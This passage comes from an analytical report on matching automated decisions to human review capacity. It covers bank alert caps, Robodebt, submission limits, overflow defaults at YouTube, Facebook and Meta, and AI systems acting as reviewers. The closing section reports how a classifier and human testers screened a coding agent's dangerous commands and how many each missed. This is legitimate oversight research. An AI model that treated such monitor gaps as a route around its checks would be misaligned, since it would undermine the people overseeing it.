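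These rates apply only to cases near the cutoff, not to everything the bank ignored. An investigator who opened two more alerts near the cutoff could expect to find one transaction that the bank was legally required to report. Employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank didn't have enough investigators to handle the additional alerts.

According to the agreed facts, the bank stopped the tests in April 2012 mainly because they kept finding suspicious activity that it lacked the staff to deal with. The minutes recorded a different reason, that most of the suspicious customers below the threshold would eventually rise above it. The employee who devised this explanation admitted that it was based on a small sample, in which fewer than half had done so. Even if it had been true, the bank would have investigated those customers late.

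Later that year, a new head of the programme ordered an end to the fixed number of score-based alerts. In February 2013, the bank replaced the fixed number with a score threshold, which on paper is the risk-based method that regulators want. But staff had chosen the threshold to reproduce the old limit, and the software continued to produce about 500 alerts a month. An auditor who checked whether the bank used a threshold, but not how the bank chose it, would have found nothing wrong.

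The bank later reviewed several six-month periods. *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* reports that this produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 late reports. FinCEN attributes 1,528 of those reports, covering more than $318 million in suspicious activity, to the suppression of alerts. The rest concerned high-risk customers and transfers that the bank hadn't monitored properly.

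Only about 9% of the additional alerts led to a report, far below the rates in the earlier tests. The bank therefore had little reason to investigate every unusual transaction. It could have kept lowering the threshold until the tests found too little to justify more work, and hired enough people to investigate the alerts. If the 24,179 alerts had arrived over six months and each had taken two hours to investigate, an investigator with 120 hours a month for this work could have handled 60 alerts a month. The bank would have needed about 67 more investigators, on top of a team of around 30.

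The penalties came to $613 million, according to MPR News' *U.S. Bank fined $613M for charges relating to money laundering protections* (2018). The total includes $528 million under an agreement with prosecutors, $70 million for FinCEN's case, and $15 million that the Federal Reserve (2018) imposed. The agreement also covered the bank's failure to report a customer who ran an illegal lending business, so the alert caps weren't the only reason the penalties were so large.

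### TD Bank's missing alerts

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, kept alerts down mainly by not monitoring transactions. In October 2024 it pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to breaking the law on monitoring and reporting. According to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), which reproduces the Justice Department's announcement, the bank did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024. Executives enforced what they called a "flat cost paradigm", under which the budget wasn't supposed to rise from year to year.

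According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), TD's investigators fell behind, and more than 70,000 alerts were waiting in 2018. TD admitted the facts in its plea agreements but neither admitted nor denied the rest of the order. When a senior executive raised a concern the following year, the head of the global anti-money-laundering programme proposed, among other things, looking for ways to scale back "review or investigative rigor". Doing so would have reduced L in the formula.

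The bank also kept r low. At one meeting, managers approved only changes to the monitoring of high-risk countries that would not increase the number of false positives. Staff could remove a country that was no longer high-risk but couldn't add a new one. A later review of cash-machine withdrawals found that covering every high-risk country would raise monthly alerts by more than 250%. In 2020, the bank dropped a plan to include payments through Zelle, a money-transfer service, in some of its checks for terrorist financing because it would have produced too many alerts.

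A backlog includes only the alerts that the software creates. By 2020, the status of TD's investigation unit had changed from red to green because the bank had belatedly hired staff and paid overtime, but the software still wasn't checking most of the money passing through the bank. When TD compared its old monitoring system with a replacement in 2023 and 2024, it estimated that handling the alerts would require almost three times as many staff.

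Clearing the backlog of alerts also moved the shortage to the next stage. As investigators worked through old cases, they found more customers whose accounts the bank should close, and closure requests rose by 62.5% in early 2019. Until about that summer, one employee reviewed every request to close a retail account. Between 2018 and 2021, customers whose accounts were awaiting closure received more than $5 billion. A cap based only on the first team's capacity would not have accounted for this, so an organisation needs to apply the formula to every stage and use the lowest result.

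TD agreed to pay about $1.89 billion to settle the criminal case, and FinCEN imposed a penalty of $1.3 billion. Axios' *TD Bank pleads guilty in DOJ money laundering case* (2024) reports that the bank also agreed to limit the total assets of its US banks to $434 billion. Financial Services Perspectives (2024) adds that the limit can fall if the bank doesn't make the required improvements. The limit restricts the business itself, but only roughly, because a bank can process more payments without adding assets.

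Both banks eventually set limits that came closer to a cap on decisions. TD reduced cash-machine withdrawal limits in some high-risk countries in 2024. U.S. Bank had let non-customers send money through Western Union at its branches, although its software didn't monitor those transfers. Its branches handled 1.1 million Western Union transactions in 2012, about half of them for non-customers. In July 2014, the bank stopped offering the service to non-customers, in effect setting a cap of zero, which is sensible when nobody is checking the transactions.

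### When an organisation may limit alerts

Staff can also keep review within their capacity by ranking cases by the harm a review would avoid and working down the list until the day ends. This is appropriate only for a class of cases in which the organisation can accept the system's decision on every case below the cutoff. The New York hospitals that hid shingles-vaccine reminders could accept this, since orders hardly changed. The law required U.S. Bank to report every transaction it had reason to suspect, so it could not leave the cases below a cutoff to the system.

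Even in a low-stakes class, the organisation should keep testing cases below the cutoff. Suppose investigators spend 5% of their time on these tests and find that 2% of the sampled cases needed action, compared with 30% of those above the cutoff. The limit is then doing little harm. If the rate below the cutoff rises to 15%, the organisation should lower the cutoff and either add reviewers or make fewer decisions. It should agree on that response before anyone knows the results or how much the response will cost.

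### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme had no effective cap. From 2015, the government used software to compare the income welfare recipients had reported with their tax records, and asked them to explain any differences. Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 such cases a year themselves, sometimes by asking employers for pay records. With automation, the number reached about 20,000 a week.

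That is roughly 50 times as many cases, and the government didn't hire more investigators in proportion. It left much of the checking to the recipients, who had to find payslips that were sometimes years old. If they didn't reply or couldn't prove what they had earned, the system could calculate a debt from the tax records alone.

The calculation was unlawful. Australian welfare payments depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a yearly total, which the system divided evenly across the fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, so the student appears to owe money for working while claiming benefits, but actually had no income during the claim and owed nothing.

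In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging in this way was invalid. It had claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people and collected about A$750 million, which it agreed to repay. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

A cap would have reduced the number of people harmed. At the old rate of 20,000 cases a year, the scheme would have taken two decades to reach 400,000 people, and the courts would have had time to stop it. But a cap would not have made the averaged debts lawful. A reviewer with 12 minutes and instructions to check the arithmetic would have approved the student's debt, because the division was correct. Officials first had to ask whether the law allowed the calculation, and one proper legal review before the launch would have prevented more harm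 than thousands of individual checks.

### Limits per submitter

An organisation that receives cases from outside can limit how many each person submits. Naito reports that in 2026 arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, began limiting each submitter to two submissions a month. The year before, its computer science section had stopped accepting review and position papers that hadn't passed peer review, after a surge that it attributed largely to writing with language models.

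A limit per submitter mainly restrains the heaviest users, so most people hardly notice it. But it limits the total only if the number of submitters is also limited. If each person can submit two papers a month, 5,000 submitters can send reviewers 10,000 papers, and 10,000 submitters can send 20,000. Naito argues that the limit must be combined with identity checks, because otherwise people can open more accounts. Similarly, a company whose AI agents propose software changes should set the limit for each team rather than for each agent, since a team can start another agent in seconds.

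People may also respond by submitting longer or more complicated work. When the European Patent Office began charging fees for excess claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the protection about as broad. Naito therefore proposes a score that combines several countable features, such as the number of claims, pages and cited references. The institution divides each count by the median for past applications, treats any result below 1 as 1, and multiplies the results. An application with twice the median number of claims, pages and references scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. One with ten times the median number of claims scores at least 10, however few pages or references it has. Ordinary applications score 1 and go straight into the queue, while those above a set score face an extra burden, such as a waiting period.

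Nobody has yet compared this score with actual review times, so it may be a poor measure of the work involved. It could also run into legal trouble. The US patent office adopted a rule in 2007 limiting the number of claims an applicant could make as of right, but withdrew it in 2009 after a court challenge.

### Starting small

A staged rollout is a temporary cap on a new model or rule. The system applies it to a small share of cases at first, and the share increases only after reviewers have checked the results. If a rule would suspend 8,000 accounts a day, the organisation can begin with 1%, or 80. Reviewing all 80 at 12 minutes each takes 16 hours, about 7% of the team's daily working hours.

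If reviewers find no mistakes in the 320 suspensions they check over the first four days, the share with detectable mistakes is probably below 1%. If they catch only 80% of mistakes, the true error rate is probably below about 1.2%. The organisation can then move to 10% of cases and check a sample. It should choose the first 1% at random, because a trial in one English-speaking region would not test for mistakes in Somali.

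Four days is enough only if mistakes show up quickly. A lender that automates loan approvals may have to wait months for the first defaults, and by then it could have approved thousands of bad loans. It should keep the first stage small until enough loans have had time to default.

### Slowing down and stopping

An established class can have a cap that tightens when reviewers fall behind. Suppose the organisation promises to review suspensions within 24 hours. When the oldest case has waited 12 hours, the system issues new suspensions at half the normal rate. At 24 hours it issues none, and it returns to the normal rate only when the oldest case has waited less than 6 hours. The gap between 6 and 12 hours prevents the system from repeatedly switching between rates.

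The age of the oldest case can reveal a backlog too late, because a thousand cases that arrived together ten minutes ago are all still new. The organisation should also estimate how long the queue will take to clear, so that the system can slow down before any case gets old. For example, a thousand 12-minute reviews would take 40 reviewers five hours.

A stop rule halts a class of decisions when something has gone wrong, even if the queue is short. Suppose reviewers check 100 random suspensions a day and normally find 2 mistakes. The rule could stop the class on any day when they find 7 or more. Chance alone would cause a false alarm about once every eight months. If the share of mistakes rose to 10%, the rule would have about an 88% chance of stopping the class on the first day. A lower limit would catch smaller problems but cause more false alarms, and managers who get constant false alarms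 are likely to turn the rule off.

An outside ruling can also trigger a stop. Members of an Australian tribunal rejected debts based on averaging as early as 2017, but the scheme continued for more than two years. If officials had agreed in advance to suspend the calculation after such a ruling until a court settled the question, they would have limited the damage without foreseeing the flaw.

Most importantly, a stop rule should take effect without a meeting. Reports to TD Bank's board showed the investigation teams' status as red from 2016 to 2019, but the red status didn't require anyone to reduce the bank's activity. The rule should also name the person who can restart the class of decisions and the evidence that person needs. The manager responsible for volume shouldn't be able to restart it alone.

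### People who are entitled to a decision

A cap makes some people wait for a decision they may have a right to. Naito argues that a right to apply doesn't imply a right to immediate processing. Hospitals treat everyone but not at the same time, and a patent office that approves applications without reading them isn't examining them properly either. If demand exceeds capacity, the institution is already rationing review, and an explicit cap at least lets people see and challenge how it does this.

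This is convincing for patents, where the office can protect the applicant's filing date, but much less so for benefits, where an applicant may need rent money this week. Suppose a cap makes 10,000 benefit applicants wait five extra days, each day of waiting does 0.1 units of harm, and better review prevents 200 wrongful refusals that would each do 10 units. The delay does 5,000 units of harm and the reviews prevent only 2,000, so the cap makes people worse off overall.

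The agency can avoid much of that harm through one-sided automation, with a cap only on refusals. A cap on debt notices is even easier to justify, because it delays payments to the government rather than to the recipient. Where a delay would be serious, as with urgent medical treatment, the organisation may have to approve the request provisionally or hire more staff.

A cap on reviewer time also doesn't guarantee a short queue. If the system would suspend 8,000 accounts a day but may suspend only 4,000, the other 4,000 cases are held back each day, and the backlog reaches 20,000 after a working week. Naito proves more generally that reviewers never have to exceed the cap, but that the backlog grows without limit if the work admitted exceeds the cap on average. If demand keeps growing at a compound rate, reviewers under a fixed cap can handle only a shrinking share of it. The organisation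 therefore has to admit fewer cases, add reviewers, or settle on an acceptable default outcome for the cases it holds back.

### Pressure to shorten reviews

A cap also gives managers a reason to hurry reviewers. Because the formula divides by review time (L), cutting a review from 12 minutes to 6 doubles the permitted number of decisions, and the daily report still shows everyone within the limit. In the invented tests, the same cut reduced the share of errors that reviewers caught from 80% to 30%.

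The organisation can guard against this by requiring evidence before changing L. A manager who thinks 8 minutes is enough can have some reviewers work at that speed on cases with planted errors. If they catch as many errors as before, perhaps because a new tool finds documents faster, the cap can rise by half. Otherwise it stays the same. The organisation can require evidence for changes to r too, using below-threshold tests instead of planted errors.

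Someone who isn't judged on volume should run these tests and report the results directly to the people who set the budget. In 2013, new compliance officers at U.S. Bank prepared a presentation for the chief executive that listed the alert caps among the programme's weaknesses. The executive who had overseen the programme since 2007 reviewed the draft and removed the references to the caps.

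## Overflow: what happens when the queue is full

At 6 minutes a case, the organisation's 40 reviewers can review 2,400 of the 10,000 cases that the system defers each day. The other 7,600 are overflow, deferred cases that arrive when the reviewers have no effective capacity left. A cap on decisions would reduce the overflow, but staff illness or a sudden wave of scams can fill the queue even at an organisation that plans well.

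Each of the 7,600 cases still has a default outcome. If managers never chose it, it is probably whatever was easiest to program. A case needs one default while it waits and another in case no reviewer ever opens it. For example, a platform might leave a post visible for three days and then remove it. If the organisation sets only the first default, it can last indefinitely.

### Six ways to handle the overflow

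| Option | Who bears the errors | When it is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Let the system's decision stand | Anyone the system has judged wrongly | Mistakes do little harm or are easy to reverse |
| Leave things as they were | Anyone whom prompt action would have protected or helped | Harm builds up slowly, so a late decision still prevents most of it |
| Take a reversible interim step | Both sides, but each loses less | A mistake either way could be serious, and the step itself does little harm |
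| Delay the decision | The people waiting | The backlog is temporary and the wait is short |
| Bring in trained reserve staff | Mainly the organisation, which pays them | The stakes are high and the surge is temporary |
| Raise the deferral threshold | Anyone whose case no longer reaches a reviewer | Reviewers rarely change the decisions in those cases |

If an agency leaves things as they were while a case waits, someone whose existing benefit is under review keeps receiving payments, but a new applicant in a similar position gets nothing, just as if the agency had refused the claim. The agency should therefore treat new claims and reviews of existing benefits as separate decision classes, each with its own default.

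An interim step limits the harm while a case waits. A platform can reduce a post's reach, so that a harmful post does less damage and a harmless one stays available to people who look for it. A bank can hold a suspicious payment for a day, which protects a possible fraud victim but may ruin an honest customer's house purchase. If an agency keeps paying a benefit and the recipient turns out to be ineligible, taxpayers bear the loss. The agency can shift that loss to the recipient by demanding the money back, so it should decide beforehand whether to reclaim payments that continued only because of its own delay.

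Delay works only if the reviewers eventually catch up. With 7,600 cases left over every day, the wait for a new case grows by more than three days each day. Delay also doesn't settle what happens to a case while it waits, so the organisation has to combine it with one of the first three options.

Even a few reserve staff can help clear a surge much faster, though they can't make up for a permanent shortage of this size. Suppose the system normally defers 2,200 cases a day, which leaves the team room for 200 more, and a new scam adds 3,000 cases at once. The team alone would need 15 days to clear them. Ten trained colleagues from other departments could review another 600 a day, which would cut that to less than four days. The reserves need regular practice, perhaps one day of reviewing a month, and planted errors can be used to test whether they still catch mistakes.

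Raising the deferral threshold has the same effect on the affected cases as letting the system's decisions stand, but it also hides the shortage of reviewers, as U.S. Bank's alert caps did. The organisation should therefore keep testing some of the cases that the old threshold would have deferred.

### When waiting costs more than a mistake

Suppose a bank's system proposes to suspend accounts that it suspects of fraud, and 30% of these proposals are wrong. A wrongful suspension does 10 units of harm, and a fraudulent account does 1 unit for every day it stays open. If the bank lets the suspensions stand without review, the expected loss per case is

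0.3 × 10 = 3

If it leaves each account open until a reviewer reaches the case after t days, and the reviewer always decides correctly, the expected loss is

0.7 × 1 × t

With a wait of three days, this comes to 2.1, so the bank should leave the accounts open. With a wait of five days, it comes to 3.5, so the bank should let the suspensions stand. The two options are equal at about 4.3 days.

If all 10,000 of the day's deferred cases were like this one, and the same 40 reviewers took them in order of arrival, a case arriving at the end of the first day would wait 3.2 days, and one arriving at the end of the second would wait 6.3 days. During the second day, once the backlog passed about 10,300 cases, the better default would change from leaving accounts open to letting the suspensions stand. Letting them stand would also be better if the fraud did 2 units of damage a day, because leaving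 an account open for three days would then have an expected loss of 4.2.

An interim step may be better than either. Suppose the bank lets customers receive money but not send it. This prevents 80% of the harm from fraudulent accounts but does 0.5 units of harm a day to an honest customer. The expected loss is then 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.29 units a day.

| Wait for review | Leave the account open | Restrict it | Let the suspension stand |
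|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 2.1 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| 5 days | 3.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 12 days | 8.4 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

Restricting the account is the best of the three options until the wait reaches about ten days, but only if the restriction is mild. For a small business that has to pay its staff, a restriction might do 3 units of harm a day, and after three days the expected loss would be 3.1, higher than for either alternative. The bank might therefore restrict personal accounts but leave business accounts open when the wait is short.

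### YouTube in spring 2020

In March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, YouTube kept its reviewers at home and had to choose a default for much of its moderation. *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (YouTube, 2020) describes the two options YouTube considered. It could limit enforcement to what the remaining reviewers could handle, which would keep decisions accurate but leave more harmful videos up. Or it could let its software remove more videos without review, which would also take down some harmless ones.

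YouTube chose the second option because it considered leaving harmful videos up the worse error. It accepted even lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. Some of the additional videos it removed showed dares or challenges that people had posted innocently.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
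| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Videos reinstated | Just over 41,000 | More than 160,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |

The removal counts come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, the appeal counts from MyJoyOnline, the reinstatement counts from The Verge Today and the percentages from YouTube. Some of the reinstated videos may have been appealed in an earlier quarter. The first quarter is also a rather low baseline. According to Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020), YouTube had removed almost 9 million videos in the second quarter of 2019, so the increase over a year was only 27%.

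Creators appealed about 3% of removals in both quarters, but their appeals succeeded twice as often in the second, so the share of all removals that YouTube reversed rose from about 0.7% to 1.4%. The share of removals that were wrongful was almost certainly higher, since most creators never appealed. YouTube says that its reviewers normally clear millions of software-flagged videos each quarter. If the software removed even a tenth of such videos in spring 2020, it would have wrongly removed hundreds of thousands.

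These figures don't include the harm that the extra removals prevented, so they can't settle whether YouTube made the right choice. They do show that much of the burden fell on creators. YouTube tried to reduce it by normally giving no strike for a video removed without human review, unless it was very confident that the video broke the rules. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*, a first strike stops a creator from posting for a week, and three within 90 days end the channel. A creator whose video the software wrongly removed usually lost only that video, and could get it back.

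YouTube also assigned extra staff to appeals. There was only one appeal for every 35 removals, so this took far less reviewer time than checking every removal in advance. But it helped only the creators who appealed.

### Facebook in the same months

Facebook also sent its reviewers home in March 2020 and focused its remaining review on the content that could do the most harm. Rosen (2020), then the company's vice president for integrity, describes the results in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*.

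Facebook also expanded its automation where its software was good enough. It acted on 9.6 million posts for hate speech in the first quarter and 22.5 million in the second. But it relied heavily on people to review posts about suicide and self-injury, and its actions on those fell from 1.7 million to 911,000, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury*. Harmful posts that neither the software nor a reviewer caught stayed up by default.

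The shortage of reviewers probably explains only part of this fall, because the number had already dropped from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019, before the pandemic. The Instagram figures are better evidence. Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020) lists 277,400 actions against suicide and self-injury content on Instagram in the second quarter of 2020 and 1.3 million in the third, by which time Facebook had brought many reviewers back to work. Actions against child nudity and sexual exploitation roughly doubled, from 481,000 to 1 million.

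Enforcement fell in some of the gravest categories even though Facebook was giving priority to the gravest content. Rosen explains that reviewers of these posts also help the software find identical or nearly identical copies, so a single missed review can leave many copies online. Rosen adds that Facebook still acted on the most harmful posts within these categories. If so, the harm rose by less than one would infer from the counts.

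Facebook couldn't always offer appeals, which saved reviewer time. Users could still register their disagreement, and Facebook looked at many of these cases and restored some posts. It also gave up some measurements, and couldn't estimate how often users saw nudity or graphic violence that quarter. Without such measurements, an organisation lacks the evidence it needs to judge its emergency defaults, so it should reserve a small amount of reviewer time for them even during a crisis.

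### Meta's two cross-check queues

Meta's cross-check programme gives some flagged posts another human review before removal. It has two queues. One is for accounts on special lists, which include politicians, celebrities, journalists and advertisers. Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* reports that about 660,000 users and other entities were on these lists in October 2021. The other queue, which Meta introduced that year, is open to posts by anyone, and an algorithm selects and ranks them.

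The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*, published in December 2022, shows that the two queues had different defaults. A post by someone on the lists stayed fully visible until Meta reached a final decision, which could take up to five reviews and had no time limit. A post in the general queue stayed visible for two to four days. If nobody had reviewed it by then, Meta carried out the original decision, which usually meant removing it.

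Meta's target for the first extra review of a listed user's post was 12 to 120 hours, depending on severity. The average time to a final decision was more than five days. The average was about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for posts from Afghanistan and Syria, and one post waited 222 days. Meta told the Oversight Board that posts get most of their views soon after they go up, so a harmful post could reach most of its audience before anyone removed it.

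Meta said the posts that waited longest were of low severity. But the Brazilian footballer Neymar posted a video with intimate images of another person without consent, and it stayed up for more than a day, which Meta blamed on a backlog. The video got 56 million views on Facebook and Instagram. For a post like this, the victim bears almost all the harm of waiting, and deleting the video later can't undo it.

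The default in the general queue probably caused many errors of the opposite kind. When reviewers reached a post there, they found that it broke no rules about 80% of the time in early 2022, and about 70% of the time from March to May. The posts that ran out of time may have broken the rules somewhat more often, because the algorithm prioritizes likely mistakes. Even if only 40% of them followed the rules, Meta would have wrongly removed 400 of every 1,000.

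Meta's regional teams had to review listed users' posts first and gave the general queue whatever time was left. When time ran short, prominent users' posts stayed up longer, and more posts by other people came down without a second review. Meta sometimes sent posts from the general queue to outside contractors, who had less training and less access to internal tools. Reserve staff can't give the same review without the same tools as the people they replace.

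The Oversight Board made 32 recommendations, several of them about overflow. It recommended that Meta hide or remove potentially severe posts while they awaited review, have reviewers available in the relevant time zones, and stop relying on spare capacity to review most of the general queue. It also recommended clearing the backlog without raising the threshold for extra review. Raising it would have shortened the queue, but more posts would have been removed without extra review, and most of the posts that reviewers did check were harmless.

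Meta agreed to eliminate the backlog for listed users, aim for firm review deadlines and prepare plans for surges. It said it already removed some extremely severe posts while they awaited review. It also said it would explore a time limit for listed users' posts during surges. Once the limit passed, the earlier decision would take effect, as in the general queue.

The Oversight Board suggested that Meta apply the original decision sooner in categories where reviewers rarely overturned such decisions. Meta refused, objecting that this would presume a violation before anyone had reviewed the post, and that generalising by region would be unfair. The second concern is reasonable, especially if a low overturn rate in some language only means that the reviewers understand it poorly. But a time limit that ends in removal also presumes a violation, and Meta was already using one in a queue where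 reviewers had often overturned the original decision.

The Oversight Board has since reported that Meta cleared the backlogs for users on its lists and cut a separate list of exemptions from enforcement by more than half. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) describes the cross-check work as ongoing, partly through wider use of a system in which several people review the same post until a majority agrees. This may improve accuracy, but it takes more reviewer time per post. Meta declined to publish how many views harmful posts get while awaiting extra review, so outsiders can't easily tell how much harm the remaining delays do.

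### Setting the default in advance

An organisation should write down the default for each decision class before the queue fills, including a time limit and what happens when it passes. These examples use invented limits:

| Decision class | While the case waits | When the time limit passes |
|---|---|---|
| Post that may show intimate images without consent | Hidden, with a notice that review is pending | Stays hidden; the duty manager takes the case after 2 hours |
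| Mild insult | Visible | Stays visible; the case closes after 3 days |
| Personal account suspected of fraud | Open, but the customer can't send money | Stays restricted; reserve staff take the case after 5 days |
| Benefit already in payment | Payments continue | Payments continue; the agency doesn't reclaim money paid during its own delay |
| Request for urgent medical treatment | Not yet approved | The insurer approves it after 12 hours |

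If an organisation has reserved a class of decisions for human reviewers, a proposed refusal in that class must never become final just because the queue is full. Otherwise an insurer would automate denials on its busiest days, which Arizona's law doesn't allow. The safe default is to approve the request or keep the case open, depending on how much harm the delay would do.

Emergency measures should be triggered by a number that software can check, such as the expected wait for a new case. In the fraud example, the bank could call in reserve staff when that wait reaches five days, and let new suspensions stand if it passes ten. The bank should measure the wait separately for each language or speciality, because a short average wait can hide a long one for a few people. After Meta wrongly removed an Urdu newspaper's report about the Taliban and girls' education, the Oversight Board asked the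 company to add capacity for rechecking likely mistakes in every language.

The manager responsible for a class of decisions can propose a different default, but someone who isn't judged on volume or cost should approve it. In an emergency, the duty manager could change the default alone for 48 hours, after which the old one returns unless the approver agrees to the change. The organisation should record the reason and tell the people affected. In March 2020, YouTube warned creators that they might see more removals, which at least gave them a reason to check their videos and appeal.

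The software should also mark every case that was decided by default. If engineers treat a removal that no one reviewed in time as a confirmed violation, they will train the next model on the old model's unchecked predictions. The marks also let reviewers return to these cases when they have time. Reviewers should usually start with people the decision is still harming, such as customers with suspended accounts, since a month-old post that stayed up has probably already done most of its harm.

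## Machine reviewers: when a second AI system adds capacity

The organisation with 40 reviewers has 2,400 account suspensions to review each day but can review only 1,200 of them properly. It could give the rest to a machine reviewer, a second AI system that reads the evidence and confirms or overturns the first system's decision. A machine reviewer takes seconds per case and can work at any hour, so the shortage would almost disappear if its reviews counted as effective review capacity.

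The argument for counting them has four premises:

1. Reviewers' time is scarce, so without the machine some cases would get no proper review.
2. In this class of decision, the machine makes no more mistakes than a person, and its mistakes do no more harm.
3. It doesn't usually make the same mistakes as the first system.
4. A person remains answerable for the outcome and can change it.

The argument that a second AI system adds capacity has to be made separately for each decision class, because a model that is good at spotting counterfeit goods may be poor at recognising satire.

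### A software company that doubled its output

The first premise is often easy to establish. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a business-software company whose chief technology officer decided in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before the company merges it into the product.

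The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company's monthly total grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing pull requests grew only 1.5 times. AI tools did much of the extra reviewing.

| Share of pull requests | Before the increase | By spring 2026 |
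|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | About 19% | About 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. Based on the shares in the table, the number with a reviewer's comment rose from 39 to about 65, so people were doing more substantive reviewing. But the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

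The AI tools didn't shorten the queue for human review. Among merged changes that a person had commented on, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to merge in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before the increase. The company kept up by sending a smaller share of its changes to human reviewers.

He and colleagues interpret two findings as evidence against a sudden drop in code quality. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. After an AI-written change, its author was also no more likely to open a bug fix within a week than expected given how busy they were.

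These measures can't show much more than that. The merge rate is a poor measure of quality if reviewers have become more lenient. Developers revert a change when it breaks something they notice, so an undiscovered security hole or code that is hard to maintain affects neither figure. Bug-fix pull requests per developer also grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old faults or new ones.

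The study therefore supports the first premise but doesn't test the second or third. It didn't compare the shares of faults that AI tools and people caught. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written, so AI tools were mostly checking code that other AI tools had written.

### Meta's language models

After changing how it ranked cases to make better use of its reviewers, Meta (2026) announced on 19 March 2026 that it would give more of the reviewing to advanced AI systems over the next few years. It would deploy them once they "consistently perform better than our current methods of content enforcement". It would also rely less on outside contractors, which include Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

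This condition is stricter than the second premise, which requires the machine only to match people. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, Meta says that before deploying a system, it compares the system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. Meta also says people will keep a key role in the highest-risk decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police.

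In June, the Financial Times reported that Meta was using language models for about half of the review requests that used to go to people, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The plans included advertisements, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026).

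Meta says that in its latest tests, the models made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more actual violations. In March, it claimed that its systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. The gap between 60% and 13% suggests that performance varies widely between types of content, which is a reason to test each type separately.

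In November, employees gave The Guardian a much less favourable account. In *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Dupré (2026) relays their complaints that the models miss nuance, particularly outside English, and often remove posts that should stay up. Dupré reports that some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half of their former size, while Infobae reports half or a third.

Meta and its employees could both be right. Suppose people make mistakes at the same rate in every language. A model that makes 20% fewer mistakes than people on 90% of cases and 50% more on the other 10% makes 13% fewer overall, but users in the second group would be considerably worse off. If the model also decides twice as many cases as people did, it makes 74% more mistakes in total despite its lower error rate.

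Outsiders can't tell whether this is happening. Infobae points out that the figures come from Meta's internal tests and that nobody has independently verified them. The accounts it consulted included no explanation of how Meta ran the tests, what counted as a mistake or which languages they covered. The employees spoke anonymously and gave no error rates.

Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Appeal decisions are probably better than first decisions, but if reviewers regularly misunderstood a dialect, the models may have learned to misunderstand it too. Meta also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark, and test results for Gemini wouldn't establish Muse Spark's accuracy.

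Cutting staff as machines take over reviews can also recreate the shortage if too few people remain for the cases the machines can't handle. Suppose the 40 reviewers handle 1,200 cases a day, of which half are simple and take 8 minutes each, and half are hard and take 16. A machine takes all the simple cases, and the organisation dismisses half the team. The remaining 20 reviewers have 7,200 minutes a day for hard cases that need 9,600.

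### Permission requests from coding agents

The strongest published evidence for the second premise comes from a type of decision that people review badly. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users to approve, one by one, many of the commands it ran on their computers. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

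A high approval rate alone doesn't show that users weren't reading the requests. But when Claude Code asked them to approve a whole plan, they rejected it 39% of the time. They seem to have been willing to examine an occasional important question, but not dozens or hundreds of small ones.

Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command each, mixed in with ordinary requests. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands. Auto mode, in which a classifier replaces most of the requests, blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

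The classifier missed 116 of the commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have refused about 16. Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

The company was studying its own product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer would, although they knew that somebody was evaluating them. The result shows that the classifier is better than people who approve requests out of habit, but not that it is better than a reviewer who has 12 minutes per case and catches 80% of errors.

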